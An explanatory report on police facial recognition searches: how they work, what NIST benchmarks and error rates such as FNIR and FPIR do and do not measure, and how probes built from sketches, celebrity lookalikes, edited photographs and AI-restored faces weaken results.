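# Operator Inputs and the Gap Between Benchmarked and Deployed AI Performance

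## How does a facial recognition search work, and what do its benchmarks measure?

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Some uses are one-to-one, such as unlocking a phone, where the software checks one face against the owner's. Police mostly need one-to-many searches, which compare a picture of an unidentified person with a database of known faces. British forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The pictures typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, video doorbells or social media, and the software compares them with photographs police took of people on arrest.

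In tests where the tester picks the images, the best software now makes very few mistakes on good photographs. In an investigation, the operator picks the picture, prepares it and submits it to the system. The picture may be a sharp frontal view or a blurry, low-resolution one. Some operators with no usable photograph have searched with something else, as when New York police submitted a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because a suspect looked like him. Whether the published error rates apply to such searches depends on how a search works and what the tests count.

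### From a picture to a suspect

Clare Garvie, a researcher who serves as a technical expert for defence lawyers, described the stages of an American police search in a sworn statement of June 2021. Garvie argued that people make choices at nearly every stage and that the result can vary widely with them.

If a shop's security camera records a thief's face in many frames, the operator has to choose one as the probe image, the image of the unknown person used in the search. A frame with lens glare or a half-turned head gives the software less information about the face. The other frames can also matter. Garvie points out that if one frame led to a match and another led to none, the defence has a reason to doubt the match. The operator may also be able to choose the gallery, the database of known faces. A search can find only people whose photographs are in the gallery.

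The operator can then submit the frame as it is or edit it first, and some systems adjust the pose automatically. The edits Garvie describes range from rotating the face with 3D software to pasting in another person's open eyes. The facial recognition software cannot separate what the operator added from what the camera recorded, and processes both the same way.

The software converts the finished image into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Current systems do this with a neural network, a program that learns its settings from very large collections of faces. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes how training makes templates of the same person more similar and templates of different people less similar. Scars, expression and signs of age all affect the same numbers, so an operator who sees a high match score cannot easily tell which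 facial features produced it, or whether it came from an edit to the image.

The gallery faces have gone through the same conversion in advance, which leaves only arithmetic. The software compares the probe's template with the gallery templates and computes a similarity score for each pair. In many modern systems the score depends on the angle θ between two templates, *a* and *b*, treated as directions in a space of many dimensions:

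cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the two templates point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Vendors may convert it to their own scale. Garvie gives "Match 96.03%" and "535.000" as examples of what users see, and some systems show stars.

A similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are. It is not the probability that they show the same person, even when it is written as a percentage. That probability also depends on facts outside the images, above all on whether the thief is in the gallery. If the police have never photographed the thief, somebody in the gallery still has the most similar face, and that innocent person's score may be high.

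The system returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list, ordered by score. An agency can set a threshold, the lowest score at which a face is included, or it can request a fixed number of faces regardless of score. Candidate lists in the United States may contain as many as a few hundred faces.

A reviewer, who is sometimes also the operator, then compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether to pass one on. In Britain, a trained operator looks first and an investigating officer then checks the match. The United States had no certification requirement for this work when Garvie wrote. After a match is passed on, detectives are supposed to investigate further. Most American agencies treat a match as an investigative lead, a reason to look into someone rather than proof of identity, but Garvie found that most of them do not define how much further investigation is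 enough.

### Misses, false matches and "99% accuracy"

In a mated search, the person sought is in the gallery, and the characteristic error is a miss, meaning the search does not return that person. In a non-mated search, the person is not in the gallery, so every candidate is wrong and the correct result is an empty list. A detective usually does not know which kind of search they are running, but a tester does and can therefore calculate a separate error rate for each kind.

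The false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers the mated searches:

FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that fail to return the right person ÷ all mated searches

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers the non-mated ones:

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all non-mated searches

N is the number of faces in the gallery, R is the number of top candidates the tester examines, and T is the threshold. FPIR does not depend on R because a single wrong candidate counts as a false positive. Some testers instead report the true positive identification rate, or hit rate, which is 1 − FNIR.

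Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a British test of software that checks passers-by against a police watchlist. With a gallery of 180,000 faces and a threshold of 45, the software missed about 6% of mated cases and raised a false alert in 1.2% of non-mated ones. At a threshold of 63, it raised no false alerts but missed about 17% of mated cases. As long as FPIR is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the gallery size, N, because each added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance.

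All this makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches on each of three hypothetical systems, and each search returns at most one candidate.

| Invented system | Mated searches that return the right person | Non-mated searches that return somebody | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1% | 20% |
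| B | 700 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 30% | 1% |
| C | 990 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

A vendor could call each of these systems 99% accurate. System A finds 99% of the people who are in the gallery. System B correctly returns no match in 99% of non-mated searches, which are searches for people who are not in the gallery. System C gets 1,980 of its 2,000 searches right. Yet A points to an innocent person twenty times as often as C does in non-mated searches, and B misses thirty times as many people who are in the gallery as C does.

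An arrested person would care about a different figure, the share of matches that are correct. In the test, system A returns 1,190 matches, of which 990 (83%) are correct. Suppose a police force uses the same system, but most of its suspects are absent from the gallery, so it runs 100 mated searches and 1,000 non-mated ones. The system then returns 99 correct matches and 200 wrong ones, so only a third of its matches are correct, although FNIR and FPIR are unchanged.

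Real claims have the same ambiguity. The British factsheet's 99% for the Police National Database covers only searches in which a correct match was in the database. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the vendor Idemia had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces", but the percentage was a hit rate for mated searches, and 12 million was the size of the gallery. A test with only mated searches, which Kim and colleagues call closed retrieval, cannot measure FPIR.

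### Three kinds of evaluation

The international standards for biometric testing, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, separate three kinds of evaluation by how much of the real system takes part.

A technology evaluation runs software on stored data, which makes the test easy to repeat. Every product gets the same images, so differences in the results come from the software. No one stands in front of a camera during the test or has to act on the output.

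In a scenario evaluation, the tester sets up a complete system in a staged setting and recruits people to use it or walk past it. Cameras, lighting and human behaviour now affect the result, but the tester still knows who everyone is.

An operational evaluation studies a system in real use, on the people it actually scans. This comes closest to what a police force needs to know, but it also makes the truth hardest to establish. When the system misses a wanted person, there is generally no record of the miss, so testers can count false alerts far more easily than missed matches.

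The National Physical Laboratory's test shows how realistic a technology evaluation can be. In 2022 the testers recorded 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, walking repeatedly past the cameras during five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. In 2026 the laboratory ran Corsight's software offline on those recordings. With the software and threshold unchanged, the hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, though the mix of participants also differed between the days. The laboratory still left what human operators do with the alerts outside the scope of the test.

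### The NIST benchmark

The best-known benchmark figures for facial recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, runs continuously. Developers may submit a new algorithm to NIST as often as every four months, and the agency runs it on its own image collections.

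*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka) describes a main set of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, plus 3.2 million webcam images and 200,000 side views. NIST (2021) added photographs from airport immigration lanes and self-service kiosks, and searched both against the same gallery of visa-style portraits. The main mugshot trials use galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people, and NIST specifies that probe images come from a different calendar year than the gallery photograph.

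NIST scores each algorithm in two ways. For "identification" it sets a threshold, and published comparisons usually fix FPIR at 0.3% and compare the resulting FNIR. For "investigation" it applies no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates for every search, and the miss rate is the share of mated searches in which the right person does not come first. This second mode is closer to police work, as NIST intended. Identity Week's *NIST launches new face recognition evaluation* says the aims of the 2018 round included estimates for searches in which an analyst judges the candidates. But with no threshold, every non-mated search returns a list of wrong people, so FPIR is always 100% and any protection against a false match has to come from the reviewer.

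The latest results date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), part of a French identification company, announced that its algorithm had come first in all the mugshot categories, including the one with 12 million people in the gallery. It also announced that the algorithm had come first on border photographs, with errors more than 40% below those of the company's 2025 entry. The announcement does not include absolute error rates. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), the leading algorithms in July 2024 had an FNIR of 0.10% to 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%.

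*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing vendors, breaks down the results of 14 March 2023 by type of image. The table gives the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved in each category. The best software of 2026 should do better in at least some categories, and the differences between the rows are more informative here than any single rate.

| Probe image and gallery | Gallery size | FNIR with FPIR at 0.3% | FNIR at rank 1, no threshold |
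|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshot against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Webcam image against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Side view against mugshots | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |
| Border photograph against visa portraits | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Kiosk photograph against visa portraits | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
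| Border photographs at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |

The best miss rate barely changed when the mugshot gallery grew more than sevenfold, but it rose almost sixtyfold with side views instead of frontal ones. The side views come from the same sessions as the frontal mugshots and use the same standardised photographic setup, so the angle of the face accounts for most of the increase. For similar reasons, the best miss rate on kiosk photographs was about thirty times the rate on border photographs. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen, and travellers look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. The frame can also cut off the top of a tall person's face.

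Those rates also come from the best-performing algorithms. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65% of mated searches in the large mugshot gallery, which few users would notice, but it missed 24% on kiosk photographs, five times the best rate. A police force that reads about the top score and buys another product may get a much less accurate one, and the gap between products can widen as the images get worse.

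NIST discloses all of this in its reports. Grother and colleagues (2020) cautioned in a supplement that the low error rates come mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy declines elsewhere. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score so weak that "true and false matches become indistinguishable", which left the decision to a human. Yet NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) excluded both systems with a person in the loop and the accuracy of people who make forensic comparisons. NIST writes that its sister test for fingerprints exercises the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself", which is also true of the face test.

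NIST has also cleaned its test data. When staff removed unsuitable images from the mugshot set, including tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts, the measured miss rates fell. Removing them is sensible for comparing algorithms, since failing to match such an image is not a flaw in the algorithm. But the published rates then describe searches with images that someone has already checked, and a police system may not have such a check.

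### What the benchmark holds fixed

An operator, or the agency that writes the operator's instructions, can change each of the following:

- In the benchmark the probe image is a photograph of the person whose identity is in question. An operator can submit a sketch, or a photograph of somebody else who looks similar.
- NIST gives the software the image file as it is stored. An operator can rotate the face, fill in missing parts or borrow features from another picture.
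- The benchmark's images come from a few known types of camera and setting. Police footage can come from anywhere, and the operator decides which frame is good enough to use.
- NIST knows which searches are mated and reports results for set gallery sizes. An operator may have several galleries to choose from and seldom knows whether the suspect is in any of them.
- NIST either sets a threshold that produces a chosen FPIR on its own images or looks at whether the right person comes first. An agency can set a lower threshold, or none, and ask for hundreds of candidates.
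- A benchmark search counts once, whatever it returns. After a disappointing result an operator can try another frame, another edit or another algorithm, and keep only the search that produced a match.
- No reviewer takes part in the benchmark. In police use a reviewer picks from the list, perhaps without training in face comparison, and perhaps with each candidate's arrest history on the screen.
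- NIST checks every result against a known identity. Detectives have no answer key and must decide for themselves how much other evidence to gather before an arrest.

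## What happens when police search with a sketch or a lookalike's photograph?

On 28 April 2017 a surveillance camera in a New York pharmacy filmed someone reportedly stealing beer. The face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and the police department's facial recognition system returned no useful candidates. A detective in the Facial Identification Section, the unit that runs these searches, thought the suspect looked like Woody Harrelson. The detectives found sharp photographs of the actor on Google and searched with those instead. They believed one person on the new candidate list was the suspect, and they passed the result to the investigating officers. Police eventually arrested that person for petit larceny.

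Clare Garvie published the story in 2019 in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school. The centre had sued the New York Police Department (NYPD) for its records and obtained thousands of pages. Garvie combined them with files from other police agencies, vendors' marketing material and interviews with public defenders in six places. The Harrelson case comes from a presentation that Tom Markiewicz, a detective in the section, gave in September 2018. One slide described "celebrity comparison" as a technique, so Garvie had direct evidence of the practice. The section had also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault in Brooklyn.

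Garvie could not establish how common such searches were. The Center on Privacy & Technology writes only that analysts used celebrities' photographs "on multiple occasions". The NYPD counted 2,878 arrests after facial recognition matches between October 2011 and April 2017, but its figures do not show how many involved celebrity photographs. Garvie also acknowledged that many of the people arrested after questionable searches may have been guilty.

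### What the score means when the probe shows somebody else

In a search with Harrelson's photograph, the similarity score measures how much each person in the gallery looks like Harrelson and uses no information about the suspect. To connect the score to the suspect, the detectives had to rely on the suspect's resemblance to Harrelson, which one of them had judged by eye from a bad picture.

Two resemblances do not guarantee a third. One person may share Harrelson's jaw and another his eyes, and the two may look nothing like each other. The cosine formula from the previous section shows how loose the connection is. Suppose the suspect's template and Harrelson's have a cosine of 0.4, and Harrelson's and a candidate's also have a cosine of 0.4. Each pair is then about 66 degrees apart. The suspect and the candidate could be anywhere from 0 to 133 degrees apart, which allows a cosine of anything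 from 1 down to −0.68. If the ways in which the two differ from Harrelson are unrelated, the value to expect is the product:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The candidate would then look much less like the suspect than either looks like the actor. The detectives could not tell this from a high score, because the software never compared the candidate with the suspect.

This was also a non-mated search, unless Harrelson had a mugshot in the gallery, so a system with a strict threshold and no errors would have returned nobody. Better software does not help here and may even hurt, because developers train it to tell people apart even when they look alike, while a celebrity search depends on the software confusing them.

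Comparing the candidates with the shop's image, and not with Harrelson, gave the detectives one safeguard. But the software had only given them a pool of people who look like the actor. The identification rested on a human comparison with an image so poor that the software had returned no useful matches for it.

### From a witness's memory to a template

A sketch at least begins with somebody who saw the culprit. The witness has to remember the face, often after a brief and frightening encounter, and describe it. An artist who has never seen the person draws the face from that description, and the software converts the drawing into a template.

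Errors can enter at each step, and the later steps hide them. A witness may not remember the jaw, but the artist has to draw one. If the witness mentions "bug eyes", the artist has to decide how far they bulge. The finished drawing does not show which features the witness was sure of, and a well-remembered scar and a guessed chin both affect the template.

Police also use composites, faces that a witness builds with a kit or a computer program. The original British Photofit had printed noses, eyes and mouths that the witness combined into a face. Later programs such as E-FIT let witnesses choose features within a complete face, which improves the likeness. Newer systems rely more on recognition, which most people find easier than describing individual features.

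Police made all these pictures for people to look at. A force publishes a composite in the hope that a neighbour or colleague of the culprit will recognise it, but this often fails. According to *Facial Composites*, a University of Central Lancashire page, older photofit methods typically led to the correct identification of only 5% of suspects. The university has an interest in the comparison, because its professor Charlie Frowd co-designed a newer system, EvoFIT. It credits EvoFIT with helping police identify and arrest an estimated 1,500 serious offenders, so composites can be useful. But a neighbour who knows the culprit can overlook a wrong chin, and may also know that the culprit lives near the scene. Facial recognition software can only compare the drawn face with those of thousands or millions of strangers.

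### Two tests of sketch searches

In 2013 Scott Klum and colleagues at Michigan State University tested sketches with FaceVACS, a commercial program from Cognitec. They searched a gallery of 10,000 faces and counted a success if the right person was among the first 200 candidates. They chose such a long list because investigators commonly look through many candidates. The program succeeded for 4.1% of hand-drawn forensic sketches and 6.7% of composites.

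A list of 200 names drawn at random from 10,000 would include the right person 2% of the time, so the software did two to three times as well as random selection. Across 100 searches with hand-drawn sketches, a reviewer would have had to look through 20,000 faces to find about four correct matches.

A year later, Grother and Ngan (2014) concluded in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* that "sketch searches mostly fail". Their sketches were of an easier kind than those in the earlier study, but the search was harder. NIST placed the right people's photographs among 640,000 mugshots of others and checked only the first 50 candidates from each search. The best of the five leading algorithms missed the right person in 73.3% of searches, and the fifth in 81.5%.

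The artists in the NIST test drew their sketches while looking at the mugshots. No witness had to remember or describe anything, so Grother and Ngan called the results a probable "best case".

| Test | What the maker of the picture worked from | Gallery | Candidates examined | Right person among them | Expected from a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klum and colleagues, hand-drawn | A witness's description | 10,000 | 200 | 4.1% | 2% |
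| Klum and colleagues, composite | A witness's description | 10,000 | 200 | 6.7% | 2% |
| Grother and Ngan, best algorithm | The person's photograph | 640,000 | 50 | 26.7% | 0.008% |

The NIST gallery was 64 times as large and the list a quarter as long, yet the best algorithm found the right person at least four times as often. The two tests used different software and different drawings, so memory cannot explain the whole gap. Garvie nevertheless thought it the likely explanation, and the size of the gap supports that view. In 2014, software could already make good use of a pencil drawing that looked like the person.

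Both tests searched only for people who were in the gallery, so neither measured what happens when the culprit is missing from it. They do show that a sketch can lead to the wrong person even when the right one is there. Garvie reproduced examples from a 2010 study by Brendan Klare and colleagues in which the top-ranked face was not that of the person in the sketch.

### What newer software can do

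Neural networks have greatly improved photograph matching since these tests, so the 2013 failure rate may not hold for a sketch search in 2026. Progress with sketches has been harder to demonstrate. In *Matching Software-Generated Sketches to Face Photographs With a Very Deep CNN*, Galea and Farrugia (2018) described earlier methods' performance as "still unsatisfactory" for software-made sketches and for large galleries. Part of the difficulty was that neural networks need many examples, and few collections pair a sketch with a photograph of the same person.

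Some recent figures look far better. In *SPOT-Face*, Prasad and Singh (2026) matched sketches with photographs by dividing each image into about 300 small regions and training a neural network on how the regions fit together. The right face came first for 88.4% of sketches. But they used only 188 pairs from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, all frontal, and trained on 70% of them. An artist had drawn each sketch from the photograph. The 88.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well a search through a national database would work with a drawing based on somebody's memory.

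A second result from the same experiment matters more for police use. Prasad and Singh tested whether the score alone could separate true pairs from false ones. A true pair outscored a false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They explain that they had trained the software to rank the faces for each sketch correctly, not to produce scores comparable across sketches. Ranking is enough in a test where the right face is always present. But a detective who does not know whether the culprit is in the gallery would also need the score to judge whether the top-ranked face is likely to be the culprit, and this software's score would be little help.

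Other work from 2026 has the same limitation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) and *Bridging Data Trials and Task Barriers* (2026) both use a collection of 1,194 photo-sketch pairs in which an artist exaggerated the shape of each face. The exaggeration makes matching harder, but the artist still worked from the photograph. *Bridging Data Trials and Task Barriers* also uses 238 pairs with "viewed" sketches, which an artist draws while looking at the photograph or the person. To get more material, it uses image processing to turn photographs of celebrities into about 200,000 artificial pencil sketches of 10,000 people, so every line in those sketches comes from a photograph.

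These researchers are working on a real problem, the difference between a drawing and a photograph. But a police sketch also differs from the person it depicts, and their data contain little or none of that difference. Better software can learn to ignore pencil strokes, but it can't determine from the drawing that the culprit's nose was narrower than the witness remembered.

Police have also tried to search with a face predicted from DNA, which is even further removed from a photograph. In January 2024 the journalist Dhruv Mehrotra reported in *Wired* that a Californian detective had requested such a facial recognition search in 2020, using a face that the company Parabon NanoLabs had generated from crime-scene DNA in a 1990 murder case. The report documented the request but is not evidence that such a search identified anybody. A DNA prediction relies on a statistical estimate instead of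 a witness's memory. Genes give usable information about ancestry and about eye and hair colour, but much less about the exact proportions that distinguish one face from another. Two people with the same predicted colouring and ancestry can therefore have very different faces, yet the software would search with one specific face.

### Who searches with sketches?

Garvie found at least half a dozen American police departments that allowed or encouraged sketch searches. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told its officers they could use artists' renderings and forensic busts, which are sculpted heads. A working group of 15 state and federal agencies had written in 2011 that searches based on artists' sketches should be permissible.

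Vendors encouraged police to search with sketches. Amazon promoted its Rekognition software with a case study in which the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, presented the identification of an artist's drawing as a "real world example". Vigilant Solutions sold tools for turning a sketch into a searchable "proxy image". Cognitec advertised that its software could identify people in sketches, although its program had found the right person for 4.1% and 6.7% of sketches in the 2013 test.

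Police who had tried searching with sketches were less enthusiastic. Markiewicz said that the New York section had run sketches and that "sketches do not work". The Los Angeles County sheriff's user guide warned of "marginal success", since drawings do not record precise features. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, doubted that its system could produce useful results from sketches but continued to allow them.

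In Britain, Staffordshire Police have also searched with composite images of suspects, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), an article for the journalism unit Liberty Investigates and the magazine *Prospect*. One of the academics who developed the composite system told Wilding that research into such searches was still under way and that for now "the recognition rates are very poor". The assessment is damaging because it comes from someone with reason to want the system to succeed. However, the article does not give a recognition rate, the number of searches Staffordshire ran, or their results.

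The human rights organisation Liberty (2026), the parent body of Liberty Investigates, called the searches reckless and demanded a halt to the rollout of facial recognition until Parliament had passed stronger laws. In April the Home Office was asked in Parliament what guidance on image quality applied when police searched the national database with photofits. The minister (Jones, 2026, *Police*) referred to national guidance on image quality and the risk of misidentification, and left local policy to each force, but mentioned no rule that specifically allows or forbids photofits.

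### Does a bad lead cost little if somebody checks it?

Jones also gave the main defence of such searches, which is that trained officers review every potential match and must corroborate it before they act. American agencies make a similar point when they call a match an investigative lead. If the culprit never appeared on camera, a sketch may be all the police have. A search takes minutes, and even a success rate of 4% might seem worth having in a murder inquiry. According to this argument, when a search fails, a reviewer rejects the candidates and the police are no worse off.

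The NYPD's own figures seem to support this. Among 3,817 possible matches up to April 2017, the department listed only five misidentifications, with a further 385 cases still pending. But the count covers all kinds of probe images and includes only errors that somebody noticed.

Review is a weaker safeguard when police search with a sketch than when they have a photograph of the culprit. A reviewer with a photograph can see that a candidate's ears are the wrong shape and discard the match, but the ears in a sketch may be the artist's invention. The reviewer can still catch the software's mistakes, such as a candidate who looks nothing like the drawing, but can't catch the witness's or the artist's mistakes without another picture of the culprit. If the artist drew the nose too broad, a careful reviewer will prefer an innocent person with a broad nose to the culprit, and greater skill at comparing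 faces makes that error more likely. Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve this problem, because both would be working from the same sketch.

The police could then show the witness the candidate's photograph among several others. But the software picked the candidate for resembling a sketch based on that witness's memory. If the witness remembered the face wrongly, the candidate may match that memory better than the culprit does. If the witness then picked the candidate, the identification would seem to confirm the search but could simply repeat the error in the sketch.

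The danger grows with the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain an innocent person who looks very much like the drawing. According to Wilding, the British national database holds more than 19 million custody images, about 1,900 times as many as the gallery in the 2013 sketch test.

Police can still corroborate a lead from a sketch with evidence other than the face. A fingerprint at the scene can support a correct lead, and a solid alibi can rule out a false one. A search that returns an innocent person does little harm only if police look for such evidence before they act. Until they find it, they know only that the candidate resembles a drawing, which may not resemble the culprit.

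## What happens when a photograph is edited before the search?

An edited photograph can fall between a sketch and an ordinary photograph, with part of the face recorded by a camera and part taken from somewhere else. The New York records behind Clare Garvie's 2019 report describe detectives who pasted, painted and mirrored parts of faces before they searched. The practice is not unique to New York. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Policy* (2023) lists the ability to use image editing software among an examiner's skills.

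Some edits add nothing to the face. If an operator crops out the background, every remaining pixel still comes from the camera. Brightening a dark picture raises the pixel values but keeps their order, so the shadow under a cheekbone stays darker than the cheek. Too much brightening turns the lightest areas plain white and loses detail there, but adds none. *Facial Recognition*, a white paper from Vigilant Solutions, which sells facial recognition software to police, describes two more edits of this kind. Some phones store selfies as mirror images, which the operator can flip back. Fisheye lenses in cash machines stretch a face, and software can reverse the stretching.

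These edits can still improve or worsen a search result because they change the image that the software converts. *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024), from the American standards body ASTM, warns that the effect varies between systems and that editing sometimes lowers performance. But the edited picture still shows only what the camera recorded. Problems start when an edit requires information about the face that the picture does not contain.

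### What New York detectives added

When a suspect's eyes were closed, detectives searched Google for a pair of open eyes and pasted them in. Tom Markiewicz, the detective who presented the Woody Harrelson search, also described a suspect who was looking sideways, for whom the search produced no leads until detectives replaced the eyes with a pair that faced the camera. The edited picture kept the suspect's nose, mouth and jaw, but the eyelids and the width of the eye openings came from a stranger, and the distance between the eyes depended partly on where the detective placed them.

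The section edited open mouths similarly, since people in mugshots usually have their mouths closed. In one case, detectives searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted a model's lips over the suspect's, so everything about the mouth in the edited photograph came from the model. Sex, race and occupation don't determine the shape of a person's lips.

If a camera had caught only half of a face, detectives copied that half, flipped the copy and joined the two, adding some pixels to make the result look natural. Nearly all of this face came from the suspect, but half of it was a mirror image, and real faces are not symmetrical. A mole on the left cheek appears on both cheeks, and a crooked nose comes out straight. The detective also has to decide where the middle of the face lies, and a small error makes the face too wide or too narrow.

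To make a "virtual probe", the section combined photographs of two people who looked alike to the detectives. One investigator used the head of a person from an earlier case because the hairline and forehead resembled the suspect's. The resulting face had features from both people, and nothing in the image showed which came from whom. Passport fraudsters also blend faces, and such blends can sometimes fool biometric systems, according to CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*, a news item from a digital policy project. Similarly, a blend used in a police search may match the person from the earlier case, or a third person who resembles the mixture.

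In another photograph, something obscured the lower part of the face. A detective used the clone stamp, which copies texture from one part of an image to another, to "create a left cheek and the entire chin area". The detective supplied the outline of the chin, though the skin may have come from the suspect. Detectives also used a blur effect on overexposed pictures, adding pixels until the nose, mouth and brow looked similar to the suspect's.

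Detectives put faces turned away from the camera into 3D modelling software, which fits a model of a head to the visible side and rotates it to face forward, as in a mugshot. The software estimates the hidden areas, such as the far cheek and jaw, from the visible part and the measurements of an average face. Detectives had a reason to try this, because miss rates in the NIST benchmark rise sharply for side views. But an average jaw fits many people reasonably well, so it does little to tell them apart.

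### How an invented chin can earn a high score

An image file records the colour of each pixel but not where the pixel came from. Each number in the face template computed from the image depends on many features at once, so nobody can later remove the effect of a chin added during editing.

A deliberately simple illustration shows the effect on a search. Suppose a template had only ten numbers, each either +1 or −1. Six describe the part of the face that the camera recorded, and four describe a mouth and chin that a detective pasted in. Real templates have hundreds of numbers and no such division. With these values, the cosine formula from earlier reduces to:

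cos θ = (values that agree − values that disagree) / 10

The suspect's mugshot matches the edited probe on all six recorded values but on only two of the four pasted values, because the pasted chin belongs to somebody else. An innocent person in the gallery matches on five of the recorded values and happens to have a chin like the pasted one.

| Illustration: gallery photograph | Recorded values that agree | Pasted values that agree | Score with the edited probe | Score on recorded values alone |
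|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Innocent person | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The innocent person ranks above the suspect, although the suspect matches the genuine part of the picture perfectly. If strangers' values were as random as coin tosses, about 11 in every 1,000 people in the gallery would outscore the suspect. Somebody who agreed on all ten values would score 1.00, and nobody could tell from the score that a detective had invented four of them. In Garvie's example of the same problem, the original photograph shows 60% of a suspect's face, yet the system reports a match with 95% confidence.

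Editing can help in some cases, which the illustration leaves out. Closed eyes also skew the search results. Roger Rodriguez, a former New York detective who led the department's first facial recognition unit, gives an example in the white paper he wrote for Vigilant Solutions. A probe with closed eyes returned mostly candidates with closed eyes. After someone pasted in open eyes, all the candidates had open eyes and the best one ranked first. Rodriguez calls the technique extremely effective and credits it with returning candidate matches "hundreds – if not thousands – of times".

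But a search without a threshold always returns candidates, and Rodriguez does not say how many were wrong. He writes that the technique works because the pasted eyes help the software take its measurements from the right points, and that their exact placement and colour do not matter. This explanation does not require another person's eyes, because an operator can mark those points by hand. The same white paper recommends marking them by hand for poor images, and doing so adds no features to the face.

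### How AI restoration fills in a face

Pasting in a mouth takes some skill, and the detective at least knows which part is borrowed. AI restoration can change the whole face in seconds. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026), which presents a system for surveillance images, describes how a sharp face turns into a poor picture:

y = (x ∗ k)↓ₛ + n

Here x is the sharp face, k is the blur, the arrow means shrinking the picture by a factor s, n is random noise, and y is the picture investigators have. Restoration estimates x from y without knowing the blur or the noise, and many different faces fit the same y. A tool that enlarges a picture from 24 by 24 pixels to 512 by 512 has to produce 262,144 pixels from 576, or about 455 for each original pixel.

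The tool fills in the missing detail from its training. Developers typically take sharp photographs, damage them artificially and train a neural network to recover the originals. The network learns what faces usually look like and produces a likely face that is consistent with the blur. CodeFormer, a widely used restoration tool, draws on a learned "codebook" of high-quality facial detail. Diffusion models, the other common type, remove noise in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the kind of image they trained on. The result may include plausible details, such as eyelashes, that nobody in the original scene had.

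Developers acknowledge that restoration can change a face. *RA-FR* calls the detail its system generates "hallucination", although the system includes constraints meant to preserve identity. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents another restoration method, concedes that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a changed face will mislead anybody who tries to recognise the person from it. Other photographs of the same person can help. In *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025), tools without such photographs, including CodeFormer, produced attractive pictures but preserved identity less well than tools that had them. This is little use to a detective with an unknown suspect, because if the police had a clear photograph of the suspect, they could search with that.

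The field also rewards restored faces that look good. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a competition that ranked teams by the visual quality of their results. The organisers checked identity by comparing each restored face with the low-quality photograph it came from, not with a sharp photograph of the person. A tool could therefore win by inventing a good-looking face that was similar enough to the low-quality photograph.

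### Do restored faces match the right person?

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested both rotation and restoration. They used CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each test they took one photograph and built a line-up of six others, with one of the same person and the five most similar photographs of other people in the collection. Two recognition programs, ArcFace and FaceNet, then had to give the right person the highest score. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

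| Editing of the line-up photographs | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| 3D rotation (NextFace) | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| 3D rotation, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| 2D rotation (CFR-GAN) | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| 2D rotation, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Every treatment made both programs worse. The 3D tool sometimes warped the face, and the 2D tool blurred skin texture, which made different people look more alike. The damage from 3D rotation matters because police have used 3D tools for years, although NextFace is a research program and commercial products may do better. Norman and Farid edited all six line-up photographs and left the single photograph alone, whereas a police operator edits the probe and searches an untouched gallery, so the size of the effect may differ.

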